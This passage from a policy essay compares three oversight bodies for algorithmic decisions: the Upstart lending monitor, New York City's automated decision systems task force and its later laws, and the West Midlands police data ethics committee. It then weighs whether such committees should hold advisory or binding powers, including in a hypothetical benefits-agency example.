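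Keeping the results secret made it easier to summarize them too favorably. *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2024) quotes an Upstart executive, Nat Hoopes, welcoming the monitor's confirmation that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". But the monitor had found somewhat higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, though the gaps were too small to meet its test for a serious disparity. It had also warned that it could not rule out combinations of variables that acted as substitutes for race.

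Upstart's *Fair lending* page says the company still searches for less discriminatory models. Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* claims that the company's software could approve more applicants, including Black and Hispanic ones, than a "traditional" model. Even if true, this claim doesn't answer the monitor's question of whether a different version of Upstart's own model could do better still.

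A similar agreement would now be harder to get. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule stating that the main credit discrimination law does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Most commenters opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), but it took effect in July. If the rule stands, lenders have less reason to fear the lawsuits that led Upstart to negotiate. The Legal Defense Fund is representing two organisations that challenged the rule in court on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

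States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations over its AI underwriting. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that the settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure for its models. Unlike Upstart, Earnest cannot withdraw merely because it disagrees with a recommendation, since it is bound by a settlement with a state.

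### New York's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City councillor, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing, and let the public test it. Richardson (2019), in *Confronting Black Boxes*, recounts how the Council dropped his proposal in December and instead passed a law creating a temporary task force. The law took effect in January 2018 and gave the task force 18 months.

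The task force had to recommend which systems the city should oversee, how people could get an explanation of a decision, and how the city could find and remedy unequal harm to protected groups. It also had to say what agencies should publish and whether they could archive old systems. These are many of the procedures a standing committee would need, but the task force had no duty to review any decisions itself.

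It also had no power to make agencies show it their software. The law let them withhold proprietary information and anything that would interfere with police operations, and said that nobody had to comply with the recommendations. A councillor had wanted to give the public the source code. Twenty months later, in April 2019, The Verge reported complaints from members that the city had still not given them basic information about the systems its agencies used. The experts the city had chosen were asking for examples of those systems.

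Outsiders tried to fill the gap. A coalition of researchers and advocates sent the task force recommendations and a list of experts in August 2018, then wrote again in March 2019 to complain of slow progress. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published its own chart of systems known to be in use. The task force's website opened with little more than a description and a contact form. The task force held two public forums that spring and three community meetings over the summer, but its website gave no information about the community meetings.

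The New York City ADS Task Force (2019) released its final report in November 2019. In the foreword, its three chairs, all city officials, presented its proposals as "consensus-based recommendations". According to StateScoop's *New York City releases algorithm task force report*, the main proposal was a central structure in City Hall to guide agencies, along with a phased approach and more public education. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* says the task force found no quick answer even to what counts as an automated decision system. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) called the report toothless, and PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) reports that some former members, who had served as volunteers, wished they had achieved more.

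*Confronting Black Boxes* is a "shadow report", an account by outside groups of a process they wanted to influence. Its contributors had campaigned for disclosure, and one member of the task force endorsed it, so it is the critics' version of events. The critics may also expect too much from access, since a large group that works by consensus might have produced vague proposals whatever it had seen. But members could hardly settle on a definition without real systems to test it on. With ten examples, they could at least have asked whether a spreadsheet that ranks building inspections belongs in the same category as software that scores children's risk of abuse.

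### What New York did next

Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer by executive order on the day the report came out. His successor, Eric Adams, abolished it in January 2022 and moved its duties to the city's technology office. A new mayor or other executive can likewise abolish a committee that depends on an executive order.

Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. The reports give the public some of the information the task force lacked, such as what a tool is for and what data it uses. They don't include a sample of decisions, though, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

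New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, applies to private employers. An employer that relies on certain kinds of hiring software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a job applicant can't tell whether a missing audit means that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply.

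The regulator did little better. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### The West Midlands committee

West Midlands Police and the elected commissioner who oversees the force set up a data ethics committee in 2019. Its chair was Marion Oswald, a law professor, and its members have included lawyers, academics and data specialists from outside the force. The committee reviews projects from the force's data analysts and can advise the force to proceed, make changes or stop, but the chief constable decides. It advises on algorithms mainly before officers use them, and it doesn't hear individual complaints or regularly audit a random sample of decisions.

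One of the committee's first cases was a model that estimated which known offenders would go on to cause more serious harm. Members questioned the data and asked the force to explain how officers would use the scores. Using a score to offer someone help with a drug problem raises different concerns from using the same score to decide whom to watch.

The committee's best-known case concerned software that police developed with Home Office money to predict who would commit their first serious violence with a gun or knife. In 2020 the developers found a coding error in how they had defined the training data, and the system's accuracy fell from as much as 75% to below 20% when they corrected the error. The committee refused to support the project in its existing form, and the police stopped developing the software before officers had used it.

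The developers found the error themselves, and they might have abandoned such an inaccurate system without any advice. The committee more clearly helped the public learn about the failure. The commissioner's office publishes the committee's minutes and papers, and the magazine *Wired* used them to report the story that August. By contrast, British police chiefs published nothing when, in 2024, they reversed an increase in their facial recognition threshold.

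A 2024 academic evaluation supported specialist review of this kind and recommended ways to strengthen it. The study describes itself as preliminary, and Oswald, who had chaired the committee, was a co-author, so it is better evidence of how the committee worked than of how much difference it made. Measuring that difference would require knowing what the force would have done with the same projects and no committee.

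### Comparing the designs

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The paper is written for AI companies, but these three bodies differ on the same choices.

| Body | Duties and legal form | Members | Resources | Data access | Binding power | Observed effect |
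|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart monitor | Tested a lending model under a private contract | A law firm and its technical consultants | Up to $1.75 million from Upstart | Applicant and loan data, enough to build rival models | Upstart promised to adopt advice, but could refuse and lose the agreement | Better testing; no agreement on when to adopt a fairer model |
| New York task force | Recommended procedures under a temporary city law | City officials and outside experts | Volunteers' time | No right to see agencies' systems | None | General proposals and a post that lasted about two years |
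| West Midlands committee | Advises on police data projects under terms set by the force and commissioner | Outside experts | Support from the commissioner's office | Project papers and test results from the force | None; the chief constable decides | Public scrutiny and one prominent refusal |

Access made the greatest difference. The Upstart monitor could say that a particular model would reject fewer Black applicants and lose 4.8 points of accuracy. That was precise enough for Upstart to dispute, which revealed that the two disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up. Without similar access, the task force couldn't have made such a claim about any agency in New York.

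A right to data does not help much if the software changes faster than the committee can test it. An operator should have to give notice of each update and keep a working copy of the old version. The committee could then finish its test and rerun the important parts on the new version, instead of starting again.

The duty to reply was also valuable. Under the Upstart agreement, the parties had two weeks to comment on a draft report and another month to resolve their differences, with written explanations for decisions and objections. Upstart therefore had to defend its position with technical arguments, and outsiders can see that some of them were good. The agencies in New York had no similar duty. An operator that doesn't have to reply can stay silent without consequence, and the committee can't tell whether its advice was impractical or merely unwelcome.

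Publication and access can conflict. Upstart might never have opened its data if the monitor had been free to publish everything, and the monitor suspected that many other companies would have refused even on these terms. The parties still went too far in hiding the approval ratio. Publishing it would have shown the public how large the problem was while revealing very little to competitors about how the model worked.

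None of the three bodies controlled a threshold, so they provide no direct evidence of what that power would have achieved. At Upstart, it might have achieved less than expected. If the banks had raised their maximum interest rates, the software would have approved more people, but at rates some of them could not afford. Model 2 worked by changing the predictions, so a committee that could only move the thresholds could not have adopted it.

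### Who answers for a binding decision

The strongest reason to keep a committee advisory is that binding power can make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose the committee at the invented benefits agency orders the director to raise the upper threshold to 0.85. The agency doesn't hire more caseworkers, the queue grows, and a woman loses her flat while waiting for a decision. The director blames the committee's order, and the committee blames the director's staffing. If the committee had only given advice, the director would have chosen the threshold and would have to defend that choice.

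Binding power also gives committee members a reason to defend their own decisions. Members who chose 0.85 in September will be reading the audit that shows whether that was a mistake. The objection to binding power is even stronger in policing, because a chief constable answers for what officers do, while a member of an outside committee can resign without answering for the results.

This is a good objection to letting a committee run the system, but it doesn't apply to every binding power. A director who must hand over 400 files, or answer the committee's findings within 30 days and publish the answer, is still fully responsible for the threshold. The Upstart agreement also divided the work usefully. The monitor would specify an improvement, and the company could choose any technical method that achieved an equivalent one.

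A power to pause automatic rejections is harder to accommodate, because a pause also harms people. If the committee paused all 10,000 of the agency's automatic rejections, caseworkers' load would rise from 20,000 files to 30,000. Pausing only the 2,000 for applicants who scored between 0.80 and 0.85 would raise it by a tenth. The director could be allowed to lift a pause at any time if she signed a public statement of her reasons, so that applicants the software then rejected would at least know who had decided to resume automatic rejections.
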